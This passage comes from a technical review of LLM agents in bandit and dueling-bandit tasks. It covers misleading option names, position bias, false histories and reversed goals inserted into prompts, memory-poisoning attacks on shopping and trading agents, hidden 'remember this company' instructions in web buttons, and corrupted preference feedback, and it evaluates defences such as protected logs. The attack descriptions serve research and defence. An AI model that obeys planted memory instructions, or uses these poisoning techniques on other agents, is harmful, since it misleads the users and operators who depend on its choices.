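| OLMo, codes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Gemini, ranks | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Gemini, descriptions | not tested | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Gemini, good and bad words | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
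| Gemini, codes | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With helpful rank labels in the bandit story, Qwen3 picked "Highest Reward" every time and lost nothing. It behaved much the same way when the labels were swapped, and lost 79 per cent of the most it could lose. It tried only 1.7 of the three arms on average, although a single pick of either other arm would have returned more. OLMo did even worse in the clothing story, choosing the worst arm on every turn of all ten runs.

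Rank labels such as "Highest Reward" are an extreme case because they are direct claims about an arm's reward, which a person would probably believe at first too. Words like "phenomenal" are less definite, so they are a fairer test of wording alone. They affected Qwen3 less, but when they were misleading, it still had about twice the regret of UCB1.

Gemini mostly matched UCB1, except in the clothing story with misleading descriptions, where its regret reached 0.56. Austin and colleagues print its reasoning from one such run, with a user in a cold climate. The tank top earned 75 points, the midweight T-shirt 50 and the flannel shirt 25. By turn 6, Gemini had tried the flannel shirt and the T-shirt, and it ruled out the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. In the next turn it went back to the flannel shirt because flannel suits the climate, even though that shirt had earned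 25 points both times, and then it returned to the T-shirt. Most of this reasoning would be sensible in a real shop. It fails here because the experiment reversed the usual link between clothes and weather, and Gemini never tried the tank top, the only choice that would have revealed the reversal.

The set-up may partly explain Gemini's good results. Austin and colleagues let it reason without limit but stopped the other two models after 150 tokens (words or parts of words). The task was also very small. When they added two arms to the bandit story, Gemini's regret with misleading rank labels rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the five arms on average.

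Ten runs per condition are too few to establish small differences, but the large differences remained after the rewards changed. At the highest noise level, Qwen3's regret in the bandit story with misleading rank labels was 0.87.

### Negative rewards lead to more exploring

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 points from every reward, so that the arms gave −25, −50 and −75. This didn't change the differences between the arms or the best choice, but the language models explored much more. Under misleading rank labels, Qwen3's regret fell from 0.79 to 0.17 in the bandit story and from 0.90 to 0.15 in the clothing story. OLMo's fell from 1.00 to 0.38 in the clothing story, and Gemini's regret with misleading clothing descriptions fell from 0.56 to 0.27. When the labels were helpful, the extra exploration increased regret. Qwen3's regret with helpful rank labels in the bandit story rose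 from 0.00 to 0.15 because it tried every arm once.

To find where the change happens, Austin and colleagues set the first choice to the arm with the attractive label and returned a reward between −2 and 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms after a negative reward. Gemini showed this effect only with the clothing descriptions. The size of the reward had no consistent effect. Austin and colleagues suggest that in the models' training text, good outcomes usually come with positive numbers. An agent that has seen only one reward has nothing to compare it with, so it may take 25 as a good result and −75 as a bad one.

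Win rates in duels have a reference point that these rewards lack. An arm that wins 20 per cent of its duels is clearly poor, so an agent may find it easier to correct a judgment based on a misleading name in a dueling task. Austin and colleagues did not test this. The reference point also wouldn't help an arm whose name is so unattractive that the agent never picks it for a duel.

### Which option comes first

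*Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt. In a dueling task, the order in which the prompt lists the arms may affect which pair the agent picks. If a language model also judges the duels, for example by reading two texts and naming the better one, the order of the texts may decide the winner. Most of the recent measurements concern judging.

Researchers usually test for order effects by presenting each pair twice, with the options swapped. Yazan (2026) did this in *The Assistant's Ideal Self* with 496 pairs of personal qualities, such as honesty and pride, asking models which of the two a future update should improve. The winner changed between the two orders in 18.8 per cent of pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8 per cent for Gemma4-31B, 43.8 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2 per cent for Claude-Sonnet-5. An agent that guessed at random would change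 its answer half the time, so these figures mix bias with chance. Yazan also measured position bias separately, on a scale from 0 (position makes no difference) to 1 (the model always picks the same slot). GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.07 and Claude-Sonnet-5 scored 0.45.

These were questions of taste, and the models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Order matters less when a question has a right answer and the model can think first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to multiple-choice questions in each of the four positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 percentage points and the small Qwen3-1.7B's by 15.3. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the variation in the largest Qwen3 model from 12.1 points to 2.7. Li and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length are almost immune to position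 bias. But even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points when the questions were in Chinese. Reasoning can also cause a position preference. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes one that changed direction when the researchers removed the reasoning.

The effect of order depends heavily on how close the two options are. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked models which of two school texts was easier to read and which of two student essays was better, and compared the answers with human ratings. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini made the same choice after the texts were swapped in 96 per cent of the pairs that people rated furthest apart, but in only 66 per cent of the closest pairs. When its choice depended on the order, it favoured the first text 97 per cent of the time. On the essays, it favoured the second just as consistently.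 Subtracting a fixed preference for the first option won't correct this bias, because its direction changes with the question.

For a dueling agent, this does most of its harm in duels between the best arm and its closest rivals, which already take the longest to decide. An agent that settles on a close runner-up loses little per round, because that arm is only slightly worse than the best one.

Studies disagree about whether current models still have position bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the 2026 language models it tested as judges, but found it in every *typed decision model* it tested, a kind of model that returns a choice with a probability instead of free text. In *mimeo* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict in 54 to 88 per cent of pairs when the order of the two options was swapped, depending on the question and the experiment.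 The judges in that study could also declare a tie, which lowers agreement even without bias. Because results vary this much between questions, finding little bias on one task is weak evidence about another.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models lists of up to 160 options and found that most models chose mainly from the early part of the list. Reversing the index numbers made little difference, so the order of the options was the main cause.

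### Correcting for order

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the options before every choice. If software shuffles them only once, at the start of a run, the bias favours one randomly chosen option for the rest of that run. The average over many runs will then look fair, although each run is skewed.

Asking about each pair in both orders takes twice as many queries but shows when order decides the answer. An option wins if both answers name it. If the answers conflict, Yazan counts the pair as a tie, while *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports such pairs separately as comparisons the judge can't resolve, because an average would hide them.

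Both methods stop the bias from favouring one option, but they can't restore the information it has displaced. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how much is lost. Let D be the share of times a judge picks the first of two equally good options minus the share of times it picks the second. Averaged over both orders, the judge is fair, but near equality its verdicts respond to a difference in quality only

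1 − D²

times as strongly as they would without the bias. A judge that picks the first option 90 per cent of the time has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so 1 − 0.64 = 36 per cent of the response remains. In a dueling task, a small gap would shrink to 36 per cent of its size. Because the number of duels needed grows with 1/ε², the agent would need nearly eight times as many. One judge in Liu and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first option in more than 99 per cent of the swapped comparisons. No amount of averaging gets much out of a judge like that.

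Averaging the two orders helps less when the bias is milder. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points, and only the largest gain was clearly not due to chance.

Repeating a comparison in the same order and taking a vote doesn't reduce order bias, because voting averages out only the random part of the answers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 identical requests to a decision model called Jev and got the same winner 98.6 per cent of the time. Swapping the order of the options changed the winner in 8.5 to 8.8 per cent of pairs. Voting can also make the bias stronger. If a model picks the first of two equal options 70 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven votes will pick it 92 per cent of the time.

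### Correcting for names

Software can replace the arms' names with neutral codes before the model sees them, then translate the answer back. In the semantic bandit, this brought Qwen3 to between 0.15 and 0.16 in all three stories, about the same as UCB1. The codes removed both the harm from misleading rank labels, which had pushed Qwen3 to 0.79, and the benefit of helpful ones, which had brought it to 0.00.

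Codes helped OLMo less, and its regret was still 0.47 in the farm and clothing stories. In the clothing story it tried only 1.2 of the three arms on average. It chose a code more or less blindly and stayed with it, which leads to about as much regret as picking at random. Neutral names remove a reason to choose badly, but an agent still has to explore to find the best arm.

A model can favor an option because of its label, even if the label is only a letter such as A or B. Removing the labels seems to be a less reliable fix than changing the order of the options. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study in which two methods without labels did not consistently improve accuracy, while rotating the options often did.

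Another approach is to keep the names but warn the model about them. Austin and colleagues added a one-sentence warning that names may mislead and need not match the rewards. In a second version, they also told the model to explore. The table shows four cases, again with helpful labels first and misleading ones second.

| Model, labels and story | No warning | Warning | Warning and "explore" |
|---|---|---|---|
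| Qwen3, ranks, bandit | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.07 / 0.47 | 0.17 / 0.25 |
| Qwen3, descriptions, farm | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.45 | 0.18 / 0.27 |
| OLMo, descriptions, clothing | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.09 / 0.91 | 0.12 / 0.41 |
| Gemini, descriptions, clothing | 0.07 / 0.56 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.25 |

The warning alone worked well for Gemini, partly for Qwen3 with rank labels, and not at all for OLMo. It made Qwen3 worse in the farm story, even though the descriptions there were misleading. It also raised Qwen3's regret from 0.16 to 0.24 in the bandit story with neutral codes, where there was nothing to warn about. The instruction to explore was more dependable, probably because it leaves less to the model's judgement.

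In all four cases, both additions raised regret when the labels were helpful. Some increase is hard to avoid, because an agent initially sees the same names whether they are helpful or misleading, and it can't tell which from its first reward, 75 or 25, unless it knows the scale. If it stays with the attractive name, its regret is 0 when the labels are helpful and 1 when they are misleading. If it tries every arm once, its regret is 0.15 in both cases. An instruction that makes the agent ignore the name therefore protects it from misleading labels but removes the advantage of helpful ones. Replacing the names with codes would also remove the meaningful names that helped models explore in Harris and Slivkins' tests.

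Whether an agent should trust the names or check every arm depends on how often the names are right. Suppose they are right with probability p and otherwise swapped as in the experiment. Trusting them loses an average of 1 − p per turn. Over ten turns, checking every arm loses 0.15 per turn, so trusting the names is better only if they are right more than 85 per cent of the time. Over 100 turns, checking loses 0.015 per turn, and the threshold rises to 98.5 per cent. A seller who names his own product can deliberately make the names right less often.

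## What happens when the history or the goal in the prompt is false?

An agent given a misleading name can discover the error if it keeps testing, because its record of wins and losses is still accurate. A false history makes that record wrong, and a false goal leads the agent to use an accurate record for the wrong purpose. Xia and colleagues tested both on GPT-4 Turbo, and in each case it ended up choosing weaker arms.

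### Ten false defeats for the best arm

In the first test, the history summary began with ten false losses by arm 5, the best arm, to each of the other four arms. GPT-4 Turbo then chose the duels, and all of their results were real.

GPT-4 Turbo kept comparing weaker arms with one another and didn't return to arm 5. In Transitive-Hard, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 could get stuck like this even when the prompt was accurate, so forty invented results made a much stronger model fail in the same way. LEAD, the hybrid agent, did not stay stuck.

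The evidence for this is a few charts showing the arms chosen in representative runs and a curve of strong regret. The rising curve proves little by itself, because GPT-4 Turbo's strong regret also keeps rising with the honest prompt. The choice of arms is more informative. In Transitive-Easy, an agent that always pairs arms 3 and 2 finishes with a strong regret of about 968, roughly as bad as random play, and a weak regret of about 429, which is worse than random play. Xia and colleagues tested only ten false defeats per rival, so the minimum number needed is unknown.

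### Why the false results last

To cancel m false defeats against a rival, arm 5 has to win m more true duels than it loses. Each true duel adds (1/2 + ε) − (1/2 − ε) = 2ε to its expected lead, so the average number of true duels needed is

n = m / (2ε).

The table gives this number for ten false defeats, rounded up.

| Rival of arm 5 | Gap, Transitive-Easy | Duels to cancel | Gap, Transitive-Hard | Duels to cancel |
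|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 | 0.214 | 24 | 0.056 | 90 |
| Arm 2 | 0.269 | 19 | 0.125 | 40 |
| Arm 1 | 0.333 | 15 | 0.214 | 24 |
| Arm 4 | 0.409 | 13 | 0.333 | 15 |

When the gap is small, individual results vary a good deal by chance around these averages. For arm 3 in Transitive-Hard, the standard deviation is about 85 duels, nearly as large as the average.

Even so, cancelling all forty false defeats takes only about 70 duels in Transitive-Easy and 170 in Transitive-Hard, out of 2,000. But those duels must include arm 5. An agent that pairs arms 3 and 2 for the whole task learns more about those two, while the four lines about arm 5 still show no wins and ten losses each at the end. Occasional tests correct the history slowly. If the agent pairs arms 5 and 3 once every 50 rounds, it needs about 1,170 rounds for the wins to equal the losses on that pair's line in Transitive-Easy, and 4,500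 in Transitive-Hard, which is more than twice the length of the task.

An agent that believes the record has good reason to drop arm 5. With its true win rates in Transitive-Easy, arm 5 would lose all forty of those duels only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But IF2 never dismisses an arm after only ten straight defeats. If someone added the false defeats to IF2's own counts, with arm 2 as the incumbent, arm 5 would stay in the rotation. If its later results matched its true win rates, it would win its match after about 193 rotations instead of 150.

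The summary also leaves out the order of the results, which is the best clue that the history is false. Suppose arm 5 does meet arm 3 again, ten times, and wins seven. A list of rounds would show ten straight defeats followed by seven wins in ten. If the chance of winning had been the same throughout, all seven wins would fall in the second half only about once in 650 cases, so a careful reader might suspect the early results. The summary reports only seven wins and thirteen losses, which looks like the record of an ordinary weak arm. Summaries helped models in the tests by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, but here a summary makes the false results harder to detect.

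Even true early results can lead a model to keep repeating the same choice. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave models two arms that paid off equally often. Nearly every run began with the arm labelled X, and early wins kept the model there. DeepSeek chose X half the time on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5, which suggests that in most runs it chose one arm almost every time. People also averaged about one half, but with a standard deviation of only 0.18. The models lost no reward by repeating their choice because the arms were equal, but the same habit would reduce their reward if someone put false early results in the prompt that favored a worse arm.

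Requiring the agent to test every pair is a crude remedy. In Transitive-Easy, making all ten pairs duel 24 times would take 240 rounds and add about 118 to strong regret, far less than the 968 from getting stuck. In Transitive-Hard, 90 duels per pair would take 900 rounds and add about 262, compared with 361 for an agent stuck on arms 3 and 2. These duels would only bring the closest comparison to a tie, and an operator who doesn't know the gap or the number of false results can't tell how many duels to require.

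### Is obeying a reversed goal a failure?

In the second test, the history was accurate, but the goal in the prompt was to minimise total reward rather than maximise it. After some exploration, GPT-4 Turbo consistently recommended arms other than the best one.

The lowest reward comes from pairing the worst arm with itself. In Transitive-Easy this adds 0.818 to strong regret per round, or about 1,636 over the task, compared with 981 for random play. Regret on this test therefore rises with skill, and an agent that reads the record perfectly and follows its instructions gets the worst score, much worse than that of an agent that chooses at random.

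It is hard to blame the model for this. If the cook wanted to know which dish to take off the menu, she could write the same reversed prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo's choices would serve her well. They count as errors in the experiment because Xia and colleagues score them against the operator's original aim, which the prompt no longer contains. An agent given only the prompt can't tell whether the cook meant it or somebody altered it, and the answer format gives the agent no way to query the instruction.

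The whole system is at fault because it let an outsider edit the operator's instructions. LEAD kept its strong regret low in this test because its classical part searches for the winning arm regardless of the goal in the prompt. This would be a flaw if the operator had actually wanted the losing arm.

The question is easier to test when an agent has two sources for its goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated share portfolio in which earning a profit and reducing emissions required different shares. The operator's goal was in the system prompt, the part of the prompt reserved for whoever runs the agent. In one experiment the operator's goal was profit, but a user message straight after the system prompt asked for low emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 kept to the operator's goal in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the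 standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Xia and colleagues did something similar but scored it the opposite way. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, the agent passes if it adopts the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. Qwen3-235B's failure to switch would have looked like robustness if an attacker had made the same edit.

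Neither experiment supports a general ranking of models. Qwen3-235B came third in the test with the contradictory user message but did badly in several others. Menon and colleagues conclude that how well a model follows the system prompt does not reliably predict whether it will stick to its goal.

### A theorem about an attacker with a budget

Xia and colleagues also try to prove that standalone agents are vulnerable. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the attacker who watches the agent's choices and can interfere at most Φ times. For K arms and T rounds, it states that there are preferences and an attack under which a standalone agent's expected regret is at least of the order of

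min{ Φ, T/K }.

"Of the order of" means up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes that, with an honest prompt, such an agent does no worse than picking its pairs at random.

The proof uses a simple case in which the best arm beats every rival by the same gap ε and the rivals are equal to each other. A random pair of different arms includes the best one with probability 2/K, so this happens in 2T/K rounds on average. Each time, until the budget runs out, the attacker alters the prompt so that the best arm drops out with probability p. The agent then loses at least ε in that round, which gives

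expected regret ≥ p · ε · min{ 2T/K, Φ }.

The bound is true, but it would hold without the attacker. Take five arms, a gap of 0.1 and 2,000 rounds. The best arm appears in 800 rounds on average, so even an attacker with no budget limit who succeeded every time would get a bound of only 0.1 × 800 = 80. Each of the two arms that a random chooser picks is a weaker one with probability 1 − 1/K, so without any attack its strong regret per round is

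2ε(1 − 1/K) = 0.16,

which makes 320 over the task. Its weak regret, 120, is also above 80. The assumption of random choice already brings more regret than the theorem promises, so the theorem can't tell us what the attack does.

The attacker adds one gap to the strong regret for each successful removal. In this example that is at most 80, which would raise the total from 320 to 400, the highest strong regret possible. A more useful theorem would put a lower bound on the regret the attacker adds.

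Random choice is also an odd worst case, because an agent stuck on poor arms, as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 sometimes were, does worse. If the agent never picks the best arm, this attacker has nothing to remove.

There is a mistake in the proof as well. Let N be the number of rounds in which the agent picks the best arm. The proof needs a lower bound for the average of min{N, Φ}, and it uses min{E[N], Φ}, citing Jensen's inequality (E stands for the average). For a minimum, that inequality runs in the other direction:

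E[ min{N, Φ} ] ≤ min{ E[N], Φ }.

With a budget of 800, if N were 0 in half of all runs and 1,600 in the other half, the left side would be 400 and the right side would be 800.

A concentration argument, which limits how far a count is likely to stray from its average, repairs the proof for a random chooser. Its rounds are independent, so N stays close to 800, with a standard deviation of about 22. With a budget of 800, the attacker gets about 791 opportunities on average instead of 800. More generally, a standard result called the Chernoff bound shows that N is at least half its average, or T/K, with probability at least 1 − e^(−T/4K). It follows that

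E[ min{N, Φ} ] ≥ (1 − e^(−T/4K)) · min{ T/K, Φ },

which has the order that Xia and colleagues claim.

That repair requires the rounds to be independent, but a language model that reads its own history doesn't choose independently in each round. For example, an agent might commit at the start of each run, including the best arm in every round of 40 per cent of its runs and in no round of the others. The average of N would still be 800, but an attacker with a budget of 800 would get only 320 opportunities on average.

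The theorem also doesn't cover attacks whose effects last beyond one round, which is what made the false history so harmful. The theorem's attacker must interfere again in every round he spoils. Against an agent that always includes the best arm, a hundred removals with a gap of 0.1 add at most 10 to strong regret. The false history requires only one edit before the first round and can affect all 2,000 rounds.

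### Memories that outlast the task

Xia and colleagues' agent forgets everything when the task ends. Many newer agents have *long-term memory*, a store of records that they add to after one task and consult during later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026) writes the storing step as

M(t) = U( M(t−1), τ(t) ),

where M(t) is the memory after session t, τ(t) is the record of what happened in that session, and U is whatever the system does to store it. Before the next session, the agent retrieves the parts of the memory that seem to fit the new request. A single false result from one of the agent's tools can enter the memory in this way and influence later sessions, even if the attacker changes nothing else. Researchers call this *memory poisoning*. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), such attacks succeeded about half the time on average, against agents that retrieved stored entries without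 checking where they came from.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed which product a shopping agent chose by planting misleading records in its memory. The agent worked in WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, and all its users shared one memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, asked for one product and added a few sentences saying the agent should look for a different one. A record was saved to the memory if the user was satisfied, so the attacker could approve his own. He then repeated the request with less and less of the added text, until the memory held normal-looking requests for the first product followed by the choice of the second.

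Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs of products, using 15 requests from the attacker and 50 honest requests for each pair. When other users later asked for the first product, the agent followed the attacker's reasoning in 77.4 per cent of cases with GPT-4 and 98.9 per cent with GPT-4o. Its performance on other products hardly changed, so the shop's owner would have had little reason to notice the attack.

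When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o barely fell, from 98.9 to 97.8 per cent. The cancellation formula doesn't apply here because this agent doesn't add up its whole history. It retrieves the three records most similar to the new request, and the attacker wrote the false records to be similar. Extra honest records helped more where honest requests closely resembled the false ones. In one of two tests on hospital records, they cut the attack's success rate from 68.9 to 31.1 per cent.

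GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, but companies have already tried a simpler version of the attack on real assistants. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that, when clicked, give the assistant hidden instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but this count doesn't measure how often the prompts changed a recommendation.

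### Misleading histories made of true records

A history can also mislead when every record in it is true. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao et al., 2026) tested this with six current models. Each model turned a set of past experiences into a memory, then used it to choose between several actions. The paper counted an attack as successful if the model chose correctly both without a memory and with an unaltered one, but made the attacker's choice with the altered one.

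The table gives the percentage of successful attacks in the multiple-choice version. In the first column, the attacker replaced part of the history with invented records. In the second, the attacker chose which true records the agent kept, without changing how many. In the third, the attacker changed only the order in which the agent processed the records.

| Model | Invented records | Selected true records | Reordered true records |
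|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.1 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 48.7 | 68.3 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.2 | 68.9 | 56.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 86.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 78.5 | 84.3 | 95.1 |

For five of the six models, selecting true records was a more effective attack than inventing false ones. The percentages come from somewhat different sets of questions, so small differences mean little, but Claude-Sonnet-5's increase from 19.1% to 52.4% is large. Checking whether each record is genuine would not detect this attack.

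The same trick would work in a duel. Arm 5 loses to arm 3 about 29 per cent of the time in Transitive-Easy, so after 35 real duels it has roughly 25 wins and ten losses. An attacker could delete the wins, leaving only the ten losses, and get the record that Xia and colleagues invented. Reordering the duels would not change their summary, because a count of wins is the same in any order. The agents in *MemForm* are vulnerable to reordering because they revise a written lesson as they go, and the result depends partly on which experience comes last.

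Menon and colleagues found a related problem when a model inherits a record of bad decisions. In their test, GPT-4o-mini managed the portfolio for 30 steps and drifted from the profit goal, and then another model took over for ten. The newer models had kept to the goal when they managed the portfolio from the start, despite messages urging them to abandon it. But after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in its direction. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

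In a harder version, the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps as a means to an end and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini made the choices for those steps and the next ten. Of the models tested from that point, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal within ten steps. The others usually identified the goal, and they put new money into profitable shares, but they didn't sell the low-emission shares they already held. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study with the same simulation, also found more drift through inaction than through action. It attributes an agent's steadiness partly to copying its own earlier choices. GPT-4 Turbo's failure after the false history is similar in one respect, because to recover it only had to choose an arm it had stopped choosing.

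Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment ten times, and results differed a lot between runs. An inherited history also had quite a different effect in their second simulation, where agents ranked emergency room patients.

### Keeping the record out of reach

Filters that look for suspicious text have done poorly against false memories. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag dangerous requests. Given a general warning, it flagged 53 of the attacker's 135 shopping requests and none of the 50 honest ones. Given a more precise warning written for the hospital attacks, it flagged 130 or 131 of the 135 hospital requests but none of the attacker's shopping requests.

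Pan and colleagues tested five defences on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58.8 per cent of the time on average across five kinds, including the three in the table. A keyword filter changed nothing, and using a second language model as a judge lowered the average to 57.5 per cent. The best defence, A-MemGuard, lowered it to 50.6 per cent. Nearly all of that improvement came from reordering attacks, whose success rate fell from 56.8 to 21.4 per cent, while attacks with selected records succeeded slightly more often than with no defence. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), work on defences has concentrated on two well-known attacks, including Dong and colleagues', and has neglected false material that arrives through an agent's tools.

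Restoring the missing records worked much better. When Pan and colleagues built the memory from the full set of experiences instead of the attacker's selection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of correct choices rose from 28.8 to 96.2 per cent and Claude-Sonnet-5's from 47.6 to 93.7. The full set also gave the models more evidence, so the comparison isn't quite even. The result still supports keeping a complete log that neither the model nor its users can edit, and making every summary from that log.

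A dueling agent is well suited to this because its history consists of counts, which ordinary software already computes in Xia and colleagues' set-up. If that software recalculated every line of the history from a protected log before each round, invented results in the prompt would last for one choice at most. To have a longer effect, an attacker would have to break into the log or the software, which is harder than adding a sentence to a shared memory.

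Other agents could check their history against an outside record. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) added invented transactions to the memory files where share-trading agents looked up their holdings. The exchange records, which Yan and colleagues used to calculate the results, still showed the true holdings. An agent that read its holdings from those records each day would not have seen the invented trades.

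Lessons written in words are harder to recalculate than counts, so *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) links each stored lesson to the run it came from and advises the agent to look at that run before relying on the lesson. If the agent does so and the stored run is genuine, it can see whether the lesson fits the new case.

Fable 5 has some built-in protection against false histories. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents invented work histories to see whether they would stick with a poor line of inquiry, but had to leave Fable 5 out of that part because the model's safety layer blocks fabricated records of tool use. Such a filter might not catch forty false defeats in a plain table of wins, since nothing in the table looks like a record of tool use. A protected log also leaves a gap, because it stores whatever results arrive, including false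 reports of who won a duel.

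## What happens when the preference feedback itself is corrupted?

A false report of who won a duel affects both the language model and a classical algorithm that keeps its own counts, unlike a false history in the prompt, which affects only the language model. Replacing the language model with a classical algorithm therefore doesn't remove the problem, and LEAD's safeguards also depend on accurate reports of who won.

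### How few false results remove the best arm

If the best arm has lost all of its first t duels with the incumbent, according to the reports, its share of wins is 0 and IF2's interval reaches up to c(t). IF2 eliminates the arm once

√( ln(1/δ) / t ) < 1/2, which means t > 4 ln(1/δ).

With δ = 1/50,000, the setting for five arms and 2,000 rounds, the right-hand side is 43.3, so 44 reported losses are enough. If an operator chose δ = 0.4 to speed up the search, four would be enough.

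The attacker needs fewer false reports than that because arm 5 loses some duels without interference. Against arm 3 in Transitive-Easy, the attacker needs about 31, as in the earlier example, or three with the looser setting. In Transitive-Hard, where the two arms are more evenly matched, the attacker needs only about 24 out of 44.

If arm 3 is the incumbent, 44 rotations through its four rivals take 176 rounds. IF2 never picks arm 5 in the remaining 1,824 rounds, which adds at least 0.429 per round to strong regret, or about 780 in total. That averages about 25 for each of the 31 false reports, while the worst possible choice of arms in a single round adds only 0.818.

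A less conspicuous attack requires more reversals. If the attacker leaves arm 5 with a quarter of the reported wins, the match lasts 174 duels and he has to reverse about 81 of them. A longer task hardly protects IF2. With a million rounds, δ is smaller and the attacker needs 69 straight losses instead of 44, but the task and the damage both last 500 times as long.

Accidental errors do much less harm. Suppose a faulty system reverses each result with probability q, whichever arm won. An arm's reported chance of winning is then

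(1 − q)(1/2 + ε) + q(1/2 − ε) = 1/2 + (1 − 2q)ε.

As long as the error rate q is below one half, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign, so the best arm still looks best. The number of duels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)². With an error rate of 10 per cent, the match between arms 5 and 3 takes 368 duels instead of 236. If the attacker's 31 false reports were scattered at random over 2,000 rounds, the match would take about 251 duels.

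### Algorithms that never drop an arm for good

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* introduced the attacker's *corruption budget*, C, for ordinary bandits. Click fraud, fake reviews and spam motivated the model. Most feedback in it is uncorrupted, and a robust algorithm's regret should grow only gradually with C.

*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) extends the model to duels. In each round, every possible pair has a random result. The attacker sees all these results and can reverse any of them. The learner then picks a pair and sees its result. C is the total number of reversals, including those for pairs the learner doesn't pick. The paper shows that earlier algorithms for finding a Condorcet winner can fail for the rest of the task after on the order of (log T)/ε reversals, where ε is the smallest gap between the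 best arm and a rival. This number grows logarithmically with T, as in the attack on IF2.

Their own algorithm, Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR), never eliminates an arm. It also picks one arm of each pair at random, so an attacker who has to act before the choice can't know which result will count. It works as follows:

1. WIWR keeps one arm as the *anchor*, its current guess at the best arm.
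2. In each round it draws a rival at random to duel the anchor. Arms with small estimated gaps come up more often.
3. If the rival has now won more than half of all its duels with the anchor, it becomes the new anchor.
4. After a set number of rounds, called an epoch, WIWR estimates the gaps again from that epoch's results alone. Older false results then no longer affect how often it draws each arm.

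Suppose arm 3 is the anchor and arm 5 has 44 false losses to it. IF2 would have discarded arm 5. WIWR keeps selecting it, and if the results are uncorrupted from then on, arm 5 evens its record against arm 3 after about 103 more duels. That takes about 510 rounds if WIWR selects all five arms equally often.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the attack adds regret of order K²C₁/ε, where C₁ counts only the reversals in duels that involve the best arm. They also prove that some growth in regret in proportion to C₁ is unavoidable. WIWR needs no estimate of C in advance. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) later removed the factor K²/ε, which is about 117 in Transitive-Easy.

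These guarantees describe how regret grows over very long tasks. With five arms and a 10 per cent allowed risk of failure, WIWR's formula gives a first epoch of about 518,000 rounds. A 2,000-round task would end during that epoch, while WIWR was still drawing all the arms equally often. If arm 5 were the anchor throughout, weak regret would be zero, but strong regret would still reach about 490, compared with 356 for IF2 in the honest example. A practical version would need much shorter epochs than the proof uses.

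### Preferences that change from round to round

In *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) remove the budget. Their adversary can set new win probabilities in every round, so there may be no fixed Condorcet winner. They therefore measure regret against the Borda winner, the arm with the highest average win probability over the whole task.

Saha and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret is of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. At that rate, halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds. If one arm keeps a fixed lead Δ over the others, another of their algorithms has regret of order (K/Δ²) log T. For weak regret, *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) proves a bound of order √(KT log K).

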